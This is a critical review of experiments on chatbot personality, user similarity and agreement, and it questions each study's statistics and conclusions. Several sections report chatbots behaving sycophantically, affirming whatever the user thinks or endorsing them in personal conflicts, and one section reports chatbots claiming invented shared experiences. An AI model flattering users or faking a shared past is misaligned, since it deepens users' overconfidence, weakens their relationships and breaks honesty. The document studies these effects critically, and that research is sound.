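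Steadier answers would also bring users' ratings closer together, even if the users had not become more alike. Li and colleagues did not compare this result with the impersonal group, where the differences between pairs of users might have fallen similarly. The scale could also shrink these differences, because nobody can rate themselves below zero for stinginess. If everyone's rating drops, people who began near zero have little room to move, so the others end up closer to them.

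The 46 users' descriptions of themselves were probably a little more alike straight after the chat, but the evidence that the chatbot caused this is weak. Li and colleagues warn that such shifts could accumulate when millions of people use the same system. Their experiment covered one conversation, with no follow-up questionnaire, so it cannot show whether the change lasted.

### How much more enjoyable

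Across all 92 participants, those who converged more enjoyed the conversation more. Li and colleagues estimated this link with a path model, a set of regressions that splits the relation between two variables into paths through other variables. The total effect was 0.951, which they label β. That symbol often marks a standardised coefficient, but a standardised coefficient of 0.951 would mean that convergence and enjoyment rose and fell almost together. That can't be right, because their ordinary regression of enjoyment on convergence gives 0.323 with the same background factors held constant.

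The figure makes sense if it is in raw units, so that a user who converges by one unit of distance would enjoy the conversation 0.951 points more on the seven-point scale. The two results agree if enjoyment ratings had a spread of about 1.45 points, which is plausible for this kind of question.

Few users converged by a whole unit. For the average convergence of 0.251, the model predicts

0.951 × 0.251 ≈ 0.24 points

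more enjoyment than for a user who did not move at all. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.06 to 0.41 points. Even the top of that range is less than half a step on the scale. The estimate also depends noticeably on a few people. One of the personal questions asked users about their most unique personality trait, and when Li and colleagues left out the three participants who had discussed it, the total effect dropped from 0.951 to 0.748.

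Li and colleagues propose that a user who has become more like the chatbot judges its personality more accurately, that this accuracy creates a sense of shared reality, and that shared reality makes the conversation enjoyable. Multiplying the model's coefficients for these three steps gives an estimated effect of 0.881 × 0.326 × 0.902 = 0.259.

| Route from convergence to enjoyment | Effect per unit of convergence | Points for the average user |
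|---|---|---|
| Through accuracy, then shared reality | 0.259 | 0.07 |
| Through shared reality alone | 0.683 | 0.17 |
| Through accuracy alone | −0.101 | −0.03 |
| Direct | 0.109 | 0.03 |

Li and colleagues highlight the staged route in their summary of the findings, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the total. Nearly three quarters comes through shared reality without involving accuracy. The effects in the bottom two rows are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

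The order of the questions is a more serious problem for both of the larger routes. Shared reality has to come before enjoyment in order to produce it, but participants answered the single question about enjoyment before any about shared reality or the chatbot's traits. Someone who has just said they enjoyed a conversation has a reason to agree that it "felt very real", one of the eight shared-reality items. The same results would appear if enjoyment influenced the later answers.

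Accuracy is also doubtful because participants rated the chatbot on the same 20 traits they had just used to rate themselves, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that one set of answers may have anchored the other. If people partly copied their own ratings, those who had moved towards the chatbot's profile would appear to judge it better without having learned anything about it. The score may also reflect goodwill. GPT-4o rated itself at about 0.65 or more on every flattering trait and about 0.17 or less on every unflattering one, so a user who simply thinks well of it will score as accurate.

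The random assignment of topics allows a partial check on whether convergence causes enjoyment. If it does, the personal group's extra 0.195 of convergence should have made its chats a little under 0.2 points more enjoyable. Li and colleagues do not report how enjoyment differed between the groups. With 46 people in each group, chance could easily produce or hide a difference of that size, and people may enjoy talking about themselves regardless of convergence.

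### Moving towards a flattering profile

A good mood alone could lead users both to enjoy the conversation and to see themselves as more like GPT-4o, because nearly everything in GPT-4o's profile is complimentary. The same problem would arise with most other chatbots. In a study published in November 2026 and described in Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, the psychologist Sophie Körner and two colleagues asked seven language models, including GPT-4o, and 70 people to describe themselves in German. The models came out as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people. Ten human raters who read the descriptions gave the models higher scores on every trait, especially emotional stability. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that GPT-4o averaged 4.27 for agreeableness on a five-point scale, compared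 with 3.66 for people, and 1.98 for neuroticism, compared with 3.04. GPT-4o was about average on extraversion.

Some of this may come from the questionnaires. PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards* reports that models including GPT-4 skew their answers towards socially desirable traits, and that newer and larger models do so more. *The Personality Illusion* finds that a model's answers about its own traits do not reliably predict how it behaves. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn that these answers may not match the personality people perceive in conversation.

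Li and colleagues' participants saw GPT-4o roughly as it had described itself. Their average ratings of it across the 20 traits correlated with its own at r = 0.954. But twelve of the traits are flattering and eight are unflattering, and any polite chatbot would score high on the first group and low on the second. The correlation therefore shows that users found GPT-4o pleasant, but it is little evidence that they noticed anything particular to it.

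The published averages for each trait allow a rough test of the two explanations, which predict different changes where users rated themselves clearly more favourably than the chatbot rated itself. This was the case for four traits: generosity, organisation, affection and loyalty. After the conversation, users' self-ratings had moved towards GPT-4o's on affection and loyalty, and away from them on generosity and organisation. The largest shift was 0.02, for loyalty, so the four traits favour neither explanation.

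Summed over all 20 traits, users' average ratings moved 0.47 towards the chatbot's, but the distance between individual users and the chatbot fell by only 0.25. Some of the movement must therefore have been beyond the chatbot's ratings, and so away from them. For example, a user who already claimed to be less vain than GPT-4o might then have claimed to be even less vain. This apparent movement away is what we would expect if users were simply describing themselves more favourably, because users drawn to the chatbot's profile would have moved back towards it.

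About two thirds of the 0.47 came from the unflattering traits. Users' average ratings fell on all eight, including "selfish" and "vain". Good spirits may explain this, but the drop also resembles "initial elevation", which *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* describes as people reporting more of something the first time they are asked than they do later, for no apparent reason. Several studies have found it for passing negative states, though not all the evidence agrees, and lasting traits such as stinginess may behave differently. *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data* found that the average and spread of answers differed between the first day and a week later, and cautions that such patterns could distort even experiments with a control group.

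Users may still have converged on the chatbot to some extent. The personal group moved further than the impersonal one, and Welker and colleagues' comparison with people who had not talked makes it plausible that conversation can shift how people see themselves. But convergence is hard to detect when the chatbot has an attractive personality, because liking oneself more and becoming more like the chatbot look almost the same. A study could distinguish them by using a cranky, jealous chatbot. Users who converged on it would rate themselves as crankier afterwards, while users who had only enjoyed the chat would rate themselves as less cranky. Li and colleagues suspect that people would engage less with such a chatbot and converge on it less, but they tested only GPT-4o's default manner.

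## Experiments that give the chatbot a personality

Researchers can separate the effect of similarity from that of a good mood by giving the chatbot a less attractive personality than GPT-4o's default. Castiello and colleagues ran three experiments in which each participant chatted with two versions of the same model and then rated both. They used this approach in some of the experiments.

Participants knew that both partners were AI systems. The researchers told them the aim was to find out whether they would get along with each one if it were a real person. Participants then rated each chatbot on the six affiliation items, whose average can range from −2 to +2.

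| Chatbots compared | People analysed | Model and date | Higher-rated chatbot | Size of the preference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious or calm | 89 | GPT-4, October 2023 | Calm | 0.62 |
| Outgoing or reserved | 97 | GPT-4, August 2024 | Outgoing, but not significantly | 0.14 |
| Mirror or inverse of the user | 100 | GPT-4.1, June 2025 | Mirror | 0.57 |

Here d is the average gap between a person's two ratings, divided by how much that gap varied from person to person. It can't be compared directly with the d from a study in which each person meets only one chatbot.

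### Anxious or calm

The researchers based the first pair of prompts on a standard anxiety questionnaire. They told the anxious chatbot that it "almost always" felt nervous and restless, and in a sample reply it called its life overwhelming. Each chat ended after 31 turns or ten minutes. The researchers limited the model to its instructions and the last eight turns to stop it from drifting towards the participant's writing style.

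In the prompts that Castiello and colleagues published with the preprint, eight of the 20 statements point the wrong way, apparently by mistake. In these, the calm chatbot "often" has disturbing thoughts and feels inadequate, whereas the anxious one only "sometimes" does, and is often content. The other statements evidently outweighed these, because the anxious chatbot still wrote far more negative messages than the calm one (d = 1.58) and far fewer positive ones (d = 2.93). The researchers used another copy of GPT-4 to classify each message as positive, negative, neutral or mixed.

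Participants as a whole clearly preferred the calm chatbot. It averaged 0.61 for affiliation, against −0.20 for the anxious one. (The article prints −20, which the scale does not allow.)

The gap was smaller for more anxious participants. To show this, the researchers correlated each person's anxiety score with the difference between their two ratings, using ranks in place of raw scores. They report a correlation of ρ = 0.22, with p = 0.009 and d = 0.57. These figures do not fit each other. With 89 people, a correlation of 0.22 gives

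t = 0.22 × √(87 / (1 − 0.22²)) ≈ 2.10

which corresponds to a p of about 0.04 and a d of about 0.45. A correlation of about 0.27 would produce both the printed p and the printed d, so 0.22 is probably a misprint. The result is statistically significant either way, but the evidence is a good deal weaker if 0.22 is right.

More anxious participants rated the anxious chatbot higher than less anxious participants did (ρ = 0.30), while ratings of the calm chatbot hardly varied with anxiety (ρ = −0.10, p = 0.34). This does not show that anxious people preferred the anxious chatbot, because none of the reported tests compares the two chatbots among anxious users alone. The abstract reports that people with anxiety felt "a stronger connection" to the anxious chatbot, which a reader could easily take to mean stronger than to the calm one.

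Participants also wrote more negative messages to the anxious chatbot than to the calm one (d = 0.50), and the difference was larger for more anxious people (r = 0.28). UX Magazine's *Your users know it's a machine* describes a feedback loop in which a system tuned for rapport would learn to match anxious users' worry, those users would write more anxiously, and the system would match that too. The experiment gives some support to the second step but little to the first, because a system that maximised affiliation among these participants would have chosen the calm manner.

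### Outgoing or reserved

In the second experiment, the outgoing chatbot averaged 0.55 and the reserved one 0.36, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.157). More extroverted participants tended to rate the outgoing chatbot higher (ρ = 0.28), but extroversion had almost no correlation with ratings of the reserved one (ρ = 0.02).

Introverts therefore did not rate a chatbot more highly when it was supposed to resemble them, which is consistent with the low ratings from introverts in Eder and colleagues' study. Castiello and colleagues suggest that reserve is hard to convey in a short written chat. Their word counts weaken this explanation somewhat, since the reserved chatbot distinctively used words like "quiet", "reading" and "calm". Another possible explanation is the prompt, which described someone who almost never radiates joy, almost never has a lot of fun and almost always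 avoids contact with others. Introverts who like a quiet evening with a friend may not have recognised themselves in that description.

The link between extraversion and the difference in ratings was modest (ρ = 0.21, p = 0.035). The researchers did not preregister either of the first two experiments, meaning they did not publicly record their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. They had planned a regression but switched to rank correlations, partly because the scores were far from bell-shaped. They report that a conventional analysis shows a link in the same direction.

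### A mirror and its opposite

The third experiment is the strongest of the three. The researchers preregistered it and had every participant interact with both a chatbot that matched their own Big Five scores and one with the opposite scores, so they no longer had to rely on some participants happening to resemble the chatbot.

On average, participants rated the mirror higher than the inverse (d = 0.57, 95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.78), and 64% of them preferred it. The other 36% include anyone who rated the two equally, so UX Magazine's conclusion that about a third connected more with their opposite may be too high. The two chatbots also barely differed for people with middling scores, whose preferences may therefore have been due to chance. Consistent with this, the preference for the mirror was stronger when the two profiles differed more, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.045).

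The procedure may have encouraged participants to look for similarities. They filled in a personality questionnaire just before the chats. According to the preprint's supplement, they then read on the rating form that the questions would help "match you with the ideal chatbot", and the first item was about how similar each chatbot felt. Someone who guessed the study's purpose could have given the expected answer.

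### Likeness or pleasantness

Reversing a personality can also make it unpleasant, which is a more serious problem. One invented example is a user who is warm, calm, organised and curious, and neither outgoing nor shy. The last column follows the wording of the researchers' prompt.

| Trait | User and mirror | Inverse | How the inverse should write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4 | 2 | Conventionally and practically |
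| Conscientiousness | 4 | 2 | Spontaneously, sometimes carelessly |
| Extraversion | 3 | 3 | No different from the mirror |
| Agreeableness | 4.5 | 1.5 | Sceptically, critically or bluntly |
| Neuroticism | 1.5 | 4.5 | Anxiously and self-consciously |

This user chooses between a friendly, steady chatbot and a critical, anxious one, and could prefer the first without caring about similarity. A blunt, anxious user might also prefer it, even though its personality would be the opposite of theirs.

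Mirrors did in fact write more positive messages than inverses (d = 1.00) and fewer negative ones (d = 0.74). These differences should have roughly cancelled out if the sample had contained as many disagreeable, anxious people as agreeable, calm ones. They didn't, so the mirror was usually the nicer partner.

A little algebra shows what it would take to separate the two explanations. Let a be a user's agreeableness on a scale centred on zero, so that the mirror has agreeableness a and the inverse −a. Suppose that each point of likeness is worth L to the user and each point of agreeableness in the chatbot is worth P. Then

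mirror's advantage = L × |2a| + P × 2a

The mirror's advantage is 3L + 3P for an agreeable user with a = 1.5 and 3L − 3P for a disagreeable user with a = −1.5, where L and P measure the effects of likeness and pleasantness. If agreeable users favoured the mirror by 0.9 points and disagreeable users by 0.1, likeness would account for 0.5 points in both groups, while pleasantness would add 0.4 for agreeable users and subtract 0.4 for disagreeable ones. With a sample made up mostly of agreeable people, researchers can estimate only the sum of the two effects, not each one separately.

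Castiello and colleagues found that more agreeable users had a stronger preference for the chatbot that mirrored their personality. So did more extroverted users, but only after the researchers dropped the traits that added little to the prediction, a method that tends to make the remaining predictors look more certain than they are. If only similarity mattered, blunt users should like a blunt chatbot as much as warm users like a warm one. The finding therefore suggests that the preference was partly for a pleasant chatbot. This is not conclusive, because agreeable people may also care more about rapport and so respond more to similarity.

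For neuroticism, by contrast, more anxious users tended to favour the mirror more, even though their mirror was the more anxious of the two chatbots. The tendency was not statistically significant, but together with the first experiment it hints that people may value some similarity in anxiety for its own sake.

In the first experiment, participants also preferred a calm chatbot to an anxious one by d = 0.62, whatever their own personality, which suggests how large an effect pleasantness alone can have. This preference was slightly stronger than the one for a chatbot that mirrored their own personality (d = 0.57), and both figures come from people who rated two chatbots. A difference in pleasantness could in principle explain all of the third result, though the pattern for neuroticism makes that less likely.

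Researchers could settle much of this by having each participant chat with one chatbot that mirrors their own personality and another that mirrors the personality of a randomly chosen participant. Across the sample, both sets of chatbots would have the same personalities, so neither set would be nicer overall. Any remaining preference for one's own mirror would be much better evidence that people prefer chatbots similar to themselves.

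It is also unclear how much more people enjoyed talking to the chatbot that mirrored them. In discussing the third experiment, the researchers list higher ratings for similarity, understanding and wanting to chat again, and lower ones for distance and difference, but leave out only enjoyment. For the first two experiments, they say matching mainly affected how similar or different the chatbot felt and, for anxious users, how understood they felt.

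Other researchers have studied rapport by looking at how a chatbot responds to what people tell it. PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* describes studies based on a theory that intimacy develops when one person confides something and the other responds with understanding, validation and care. A chatbot can respond this way even to someone whose personality is very different from its own.

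OneReach.ai, which sells a platform for building conversational AI, had a commercial interest in the topic. It gave two of the four researchers a fellowship, and a third, Daniel Lametti, is a scientific adviser to the company. The experiments ran partly or wholly on its software. The researchers declare no competing interests in the article and report that the funders had no role in the design or analysis. In a post, *People Affiliate more with AI that Resemble to Themselves*, they call the fellowship the catalyst for the work and suggest that mirroring users could increase their sense of care and trust. These ties don't show that the results are wrong, the data and code are public, and the preregistration limited the researchers' freedom to choose a favourable test in the third experiment. But a group without a commercial tie should repeat it, ideally with a fairer comparison than the inverse.

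### Turning the whole personality up or down

In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2026) varied how strongly a chatbot expressed all five traits at once. They asked 150 American adults to plan a day trip to New York with a travel assistant running on GPT-4o. Fifty people used a version set low on every trait, 50 used a medium version and 50 used a high one. They scored emotional stability rather than its opposite, neuroticism, so the low version was anxious as well as unsociable, disagreeable, careless and unimaginative, and the high version was the reverse.

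They also computed how well each user's personality matched the chatbot's. With both profiles scored from 1 to 5, the match is

match = 1 − √(sum of the five squared differences) / √80

√80 is the largest distance possible, so the match runs from 0 for opposite extremes to 1 for identical profiles.

| Chatbot | Median match with users | Average enjoyment (1 to 7) | Average trust (1 to 7) | Average perceived intelligence (1 to 5) |
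|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | 4.93 | 5.30 | 3.88 |
| Medium | 0.72 | 5.67 | 5.79 | 4.31 |
| High | 0.54 | 5.43 | 5.52 | 3.82 |

The medium chatbot scored higher than the low one on all six measures, which also included likeability, seeming human and users' intention to adopt it. It scored clearly higher than the high chatbot only on intelligence and likeability. Rahman and Desai describe the overall pattern as an inverted U, but for enjoyment the evidence supports only the rise from low to medium, since the difference between medium and high was small enough to be chance.

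Users' comments suggest why more personality was not always better. One called the low-personality chatbot "a little flat", while another found the high-personality one exhausting and compared it to "a teenage cheerleader". Pleasantness may explain much of what Castiello and colleagues found, but a chatbot can be too warm and energetic to be pleasant, at least for someone planning a trip.

Across all 150 people, a closer match was associated with better ratings on every measure, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.30. The correlation for enjoyment was 0.234, which accounts for about 5% of the differences between users. But the match depends heavily on which chatbot a person got. A user with the sample's average scores would match the medium version at 0.80, the high one at 0.62 and the low one at 0.34. Enjoyment followed the same order. A correlation between match and enjoyment would therefore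 appear even if users preferred the medium chatbot for reasons unrelated to their own personality.

The better test compares people who used the same version. When Rahman and Desai controlled for version, match explained only another 1.2% of the differences in enjoyment, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.172). The strongest evidence was for trust, where match explained another 2.5%, but that result is borderline at best because the researchers give two p-values for it, 0.049 for the added percentage and 0.084 for the coefficient. Their abstract still reports that matching "further enhanced outcomes", a conclusion that rests mainly on correlations that don't control for version.

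This doesn't rule out a small benefit. An extra 1.2% corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.11, and the researchers had planned the sample to detect much larger differences, of a full standard deviation. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of similarity, because the users who best matched the high version were those who scored highest themselves, and sociable, agreeable people may rate any assistant more kindly.

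The results for individual traits fit the pleasantness explanation. Agreeableness was the only trait on which a larger mismatch correlated significantly with lower enjoyment (−0.208). Participants averaged 4.02 out of 5 for agreeableness, so a large mismatch on that trait nearly always meant a disagreeable chatbot. However, the researchers ran 30 such correlations without correcting for multiple comparisons, so one or two would probably look significant by chance.

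### Knowing that the partner is a machine

Participants in Castiello and colleagues' experiments warmed to a chatbot although they knew it was one. UX Magazine infers that telling users they are talking to an AI is a weak safeguard, because the knowledge made "no apparent difference" to how participants responded. The experiments cannot show whether it made a difference, because they had no comparison group that believed it was talking to a human. The rating form also asked participants to judge the chatbots "as if they were a real-life individual", which invited them to disregard what they knew.

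Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) did make the comparison in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. The 334 German students in this comparison answered eight increasingly personal questions, including one about their most treasured memory, and read a partner's answer after each one. The answers came either from real people or from PaLM 2, an older Google model that the researchers had told to invent six students. The researchers labelled the partner as human or as AI, regardless of who had written the text.

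Students who believed their partner was an AI felt less close to it than students who believed their partner was human. They averaged 3.72 against 4.17 on a nine-step scale of overlapping circles (p = 0.028), a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Both groups read the same answers, so the label must have caused the difference. Students also wrote less to a supposed AI, about 182 words in total against 198, and those who wrote less felt less close. Kleinert and colleagues think people put less effort into talking to a machine, though feeling distant could equally have made them write less.

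Closeness grew over the exchange under both labels. It rose by 1.03 steps when the partner was labelled as an AI, about 85% of the 1.21-step rise when the partner was labelled as human. The test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage over human writers was not significant (p = 0.155), so it doesn't establish the claim in the article's title that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human".

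Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2026), in *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot*, found that people felt about as close to a partner labelled as an AI as to one labelled as human, with no significant difference. In a mock dating service, 307 people rated a potential partner's answers to ten questions. A language model had written all the answers. Closeness depended instead on how good and how human-like the answers seemed. This result may not conflict with that of Kleinert and colleagues. If the groups were of equal size, a study with 307 people would miss an effect as small as theirs about four times in ten.

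Labeling a response as AI or human may matter more when people want sympathy. Kleinert and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, in which people rated AI responses to an emotional situation higher than human ones until they learned the source, and then rated them lower.

On this evidence, telling users that they are talking to a machine probably reduces closeness only a little. Disclosure is still worthwhile for the sake of honesty, but it is a poor way to prevent attachment. Whether it keeps people from trusting a chatbot too much is a separate question. Kleinert and colleagues tried to measure trust with a game played for real money, but they left out the results because nearly half the players handed over the maximum.

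No study here tested whether a label weakens the effect of similarity in particular. Testing that would require an experiment in which people talk to a matched or unmatched partner that they believe is either human or AI. A chatbot's maker could also disclose that it built the chatbot to resemble the user. This should make the similarity less appealing if people treat it as evidence of a partner's qualities, but it could also backfire, as the experiment with couples and invented compatibility scores suggests.

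## Experiments with chatbots that agree or disagree

Experiments that vary a chatbot's opinions avoid a problem with those that vary its personality, where one chatbot was often more pleasant to talk to than the other, whatever the user's own personality. A chatbot that favours higher taxes on the rich isn't in itself more pleasant than one that opposes them.

### Shared opinions against shared temperament

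Eder and colleagues tested both kinds of likeness at once. Each participant discussed one of five questions with one of four versions of GPT-5, both assigned at random. The questions concerned limits on hate speech, quotas for women in leadership, space exploration, taxes on the rich and animal research. Participants stated their opinion beforehand, on a scale where zero was neutral, and afterwards rated the chatbot from 1 to 5.

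Participants gave chatbots higher ratings for agreeing with them, whether the chatbot argued for or against a proposal. For each additional point of support for a proposal, participants trusted a chatbot arguing for it 0.29 points more and a chatbot arguing against it 0.24 points less. (The researchers label these figures r, but they must be regression slopes, because correlations this large would have much smaller p-values than those reported.) Someone mildly in favour would therefore trust the supportive chatbot almost 0.6 points more than someone mildly against would, and the opposing chatbot about half a point less.

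The researchers then compared the two kinds of match in one analysis. Each figure below shows how many standard deviations a rating changes when the match improves by one standard deviation.

| Rating | Matching opinion | Matching personality | p for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.156 | −0.045 | 0.012 |
| Trust | 0.218 | −0.069 | < 0.001 |
| Competence | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.002 |

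Ratings typically spread by about a point, so 0.156 means roughly a sixth of a point more satisfaction. This effect is small, though the chat lasted five minutes at most. Participants also rated the chatbot as 0.26 points warmer for each point of agreement with their opinion.

The figures for personality are slightly negative because introverts rated the reserved chatbot lower than extroverts did. Each additional point of extroversion went with a rating 0.24 points higher for satisfaction and 0.18 to 0.26 points higher for competence, trust and warmth. Ratings of the outgoing chatbot hardly varied with the user's extroversion. Complementarity could explain the introverts' lower ratings, but it also predicts that extroverts will like an outgoing chatbot less, which these ratings don't show. Eder and colleagues suggest that people may have got used to outgoing assistants.

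The reserved chatbot may also have been a poor match for most introverts. It scored 1.27 out of 5 for extroversion on the questionnaire. The prompts also changed more than extroversion, making the outgoing version more agreeable, conscientious and open-minded. A poor match could explain why introverts felt little kinship with the reserved chatbot, but not why extroverts liked it better.

Participants took more turns with the outgoing chatbot (6.25 on average, compared with 5.68), regardless of their own temperament. When a chatbot argued for a proposal, supporters also took more turns than opponents, by about half a turn for each point on the opinion scale. Because time was so short, these counts partly reflect how quickly the participant and the chatbot exchanged messages.

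Each participant met only one chatbot, so the preference for agreement comes from comparing different people's ratings, not from anyone choosing between chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots, one agreeing, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the agreeing one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who picked another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

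### Feeling persuaded and changing one's mind

In Eder and colleagues' experiment, participants found a chatbot more persuasive when it agreed with them, by about a quarter of a point for each point of agreement. But they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. On average, they ended up 0.2 points closer to the chatbot's position. Someone mildly against a proposal would move roughly 0.4 points towards a chatbot arguing for it, while someone mildly in favour would barely move.

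A chatbot that already agrees with someone can change their view less, but only 3% of participants began at the end of the scale, with no room to move further. Eder and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be unusually good at persuading people who disagree with them, and cite earlier work in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

Part of the difference could be a statistical illusion, however. Suppose someone's settled opinion is +1.0 but they happen to answer +1.3 before the chat. Their second answer will probably be closer to 1.0, even if the conversation had no effect. If it is 1.0, a chatbot that disagreed with them will seem to have moved them 0.3 points toward its view, and one that agreed will seem to have moved them 0.3 points away.

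If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9, where 1 means no random error, this effect alone would make apparent persuasion fall by 0.10 points (1 − 0.9) for each point of initial agreement. Eder and colleagues found a slope of that size for chatbots arguing against a proposal and a slope of 0.19 for those arguing in favour. A control group that discussed something unrelated would have shown how much of this was error. The average shift of 0.2 is more certain, because the researchers assigned the stances at random and such errors should roughly cancel out.

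Even if this objection is right, there is still a gap between felt and actual persuasion. Had both chatbots changed people's views equally, participants would still have overestimated how much the agreeing one persuaded them. An argument probably sounds stronger to someone who already accepts its conclusion, so feeling persuaded is a poor guide to whether a chatbot has changed someone's mind.

### Claiming a shared past

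Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Similarity Between Humans and Chatbots*, tested a wider range of similarities. They ran three experiments, one each on shared attitudes, personality and experiences, and measured how willing people were to seek social support from the chatbot. Shared attitudes and experiences made people more willing. In the personality experiment, people were more willing when the chatbot displayed extroversion. The experiments were small, with 205 people in total, or about 70 each on average, and being willing to seek support is different from enjoying a conversation.

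Similar attitudes increased willingness by making people feel closer to the chatbot. Similar experiences did too, and also made the chatbot seem better able to help. That inference is reasonable about a person, because someone who has been through a divorce has probably learned something from it. A chatbot that claims to have been divorced has no such experience to learn from. It may still give good advice, since its training text probably includes many people's accounts of divorce, but it could give the same advice without the claim.

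Any extra confidence users gain from the invented experience is therefore over-trust, even if the advice is good. A chatbot could offer much of the same help honestly by describing what people in the user's position often report.

### Taking the user's side, whatever it is

Chance determined whether Eder and colleagues' chatbots agreed with a user. A sycophantic chatbot, by contrast, agrees with everyone, and some training methods encourage this behavior. Researchers can reproduce it by telling a chatbot to support whatever view the user expresses.

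Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that agree or disagree with users in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the unmodified chatbot, another with a version told to affirm their views, and a third with a version told to question them. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third also included Claude and Gemini.

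After a short conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people held more extreme attitudes and were more certain of them. Disagreeable chatbots reduced both, according to the study's abstract. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots, and talking to them led participants to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both kinds how to treat the user's opinion.

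*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on how people respond when an AI takes their side in a personal conflict. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants read an AI-written reply that either endorsed the poster's actions or agreed with the forum. In a third experiment, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the paper's regression estimates of how many points each rating rose or fell on a seven-point scale when the AI took the user's side.

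| Outcome | Imagined conflict, varied tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varied source label (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
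| Wish to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People's view of their own conduct changed more than their view of the adviser. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received a critical response apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an endorsing one. The live chats had smaller effects, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about their own quarrels.

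The experiments compared an endorsing chatbot with a critical one and had no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took neutral replies as approval. The figures therefore can't separate how much the endorsing chatbot raised people's confidence from how much the critical one lowered it.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one, using a second model to remove validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. Among 391 people seeking advice, the agreeing chatbot scored higher for emotional support (d = 0.54), making people feel valued (d = 0.73) and giving them certainty (d = 0.39), but not for useful information. People therefore seem to like agreement itself, not only the absence of criticism.

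The agreeing chatbot's effect on judgment was less clear. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with it did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral chatbot. This does not directly contradict Cheng and colleagues, because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right, but it does suggest that some of the effect they found came from the critical chatbot. In a three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues also did not find the inflated self-image that Rathje and colleagues reported. People who used the agreeing chatbot rated themselves relative to the average person about the same as people who used the neutral one (d = 0.06, p = 0.263).

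A more recent experiment replicated the effect on ratings but not the effect on opinions. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions with GPT-5.4-mini. They compared the unmodified model with mildly and strongly sycophantic versions and with an "objective" version told to put accuracy before agreement. On five-point scales, the objective chatbot averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the unmodified one averaged 4.41 and 4.26. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the unmodified one.

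Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the chatbots. Their opinions became stronger in 28% of discussions with the unmodified chatbot and 19% of those with the objective one, which is at least the direction Rathje and colleagues would predict. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

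The unmodified model was already sycophantic, which may explain why extra sycophancy did not help. In tests with two possible answers per question, it chose the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time. Together with the results from Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral chatbot, this suggests that people like some agreement, but that more agreement adds little when a chatbot already agrees often.

### Agreement without flattery

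A sycophantic chatbot that agrees with people usually also praises them and sounds friendly. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed all three behaviors together, so participants may have rated the objective chatbot lower for its manner as well as for disagreeing. Other experiments vary these behaviors separately.

In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, Cheng and colleagues wrote each response in both a warm, human-like tone and a neutral, machine-like one. Whether the response endorsed people's actions affected how much they felt in the right and wanted to repair the relationship, but tone had no significant effect on either. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their chatbots the same instructions on tone and style, although an agreeing chatbot will still tend to sound more affirming.

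Flattery can make agreement less credible. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with GPT-4o. The chatbot either adopted the user's position or kept giving both sides, and it either praised the user or stayed neutral. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed on a seven-point scale.

| Manner | Adopted the user's position | Kept giving both sides |
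|---|---|---|
| Praised the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Stayed neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with participants made the chatbot seem more authentic when its tone was neutral, but less authentic when it also praised them. Sun and Wang argue that authenticity affects trust, but their evidence for this is a statistical model of participants' answers. The evidence that agreement and praise interact is also modest (p = 0.033), and participants rated the praising chatbot only slightly more complimentary than the neutral one (4.97 versus 4.81).

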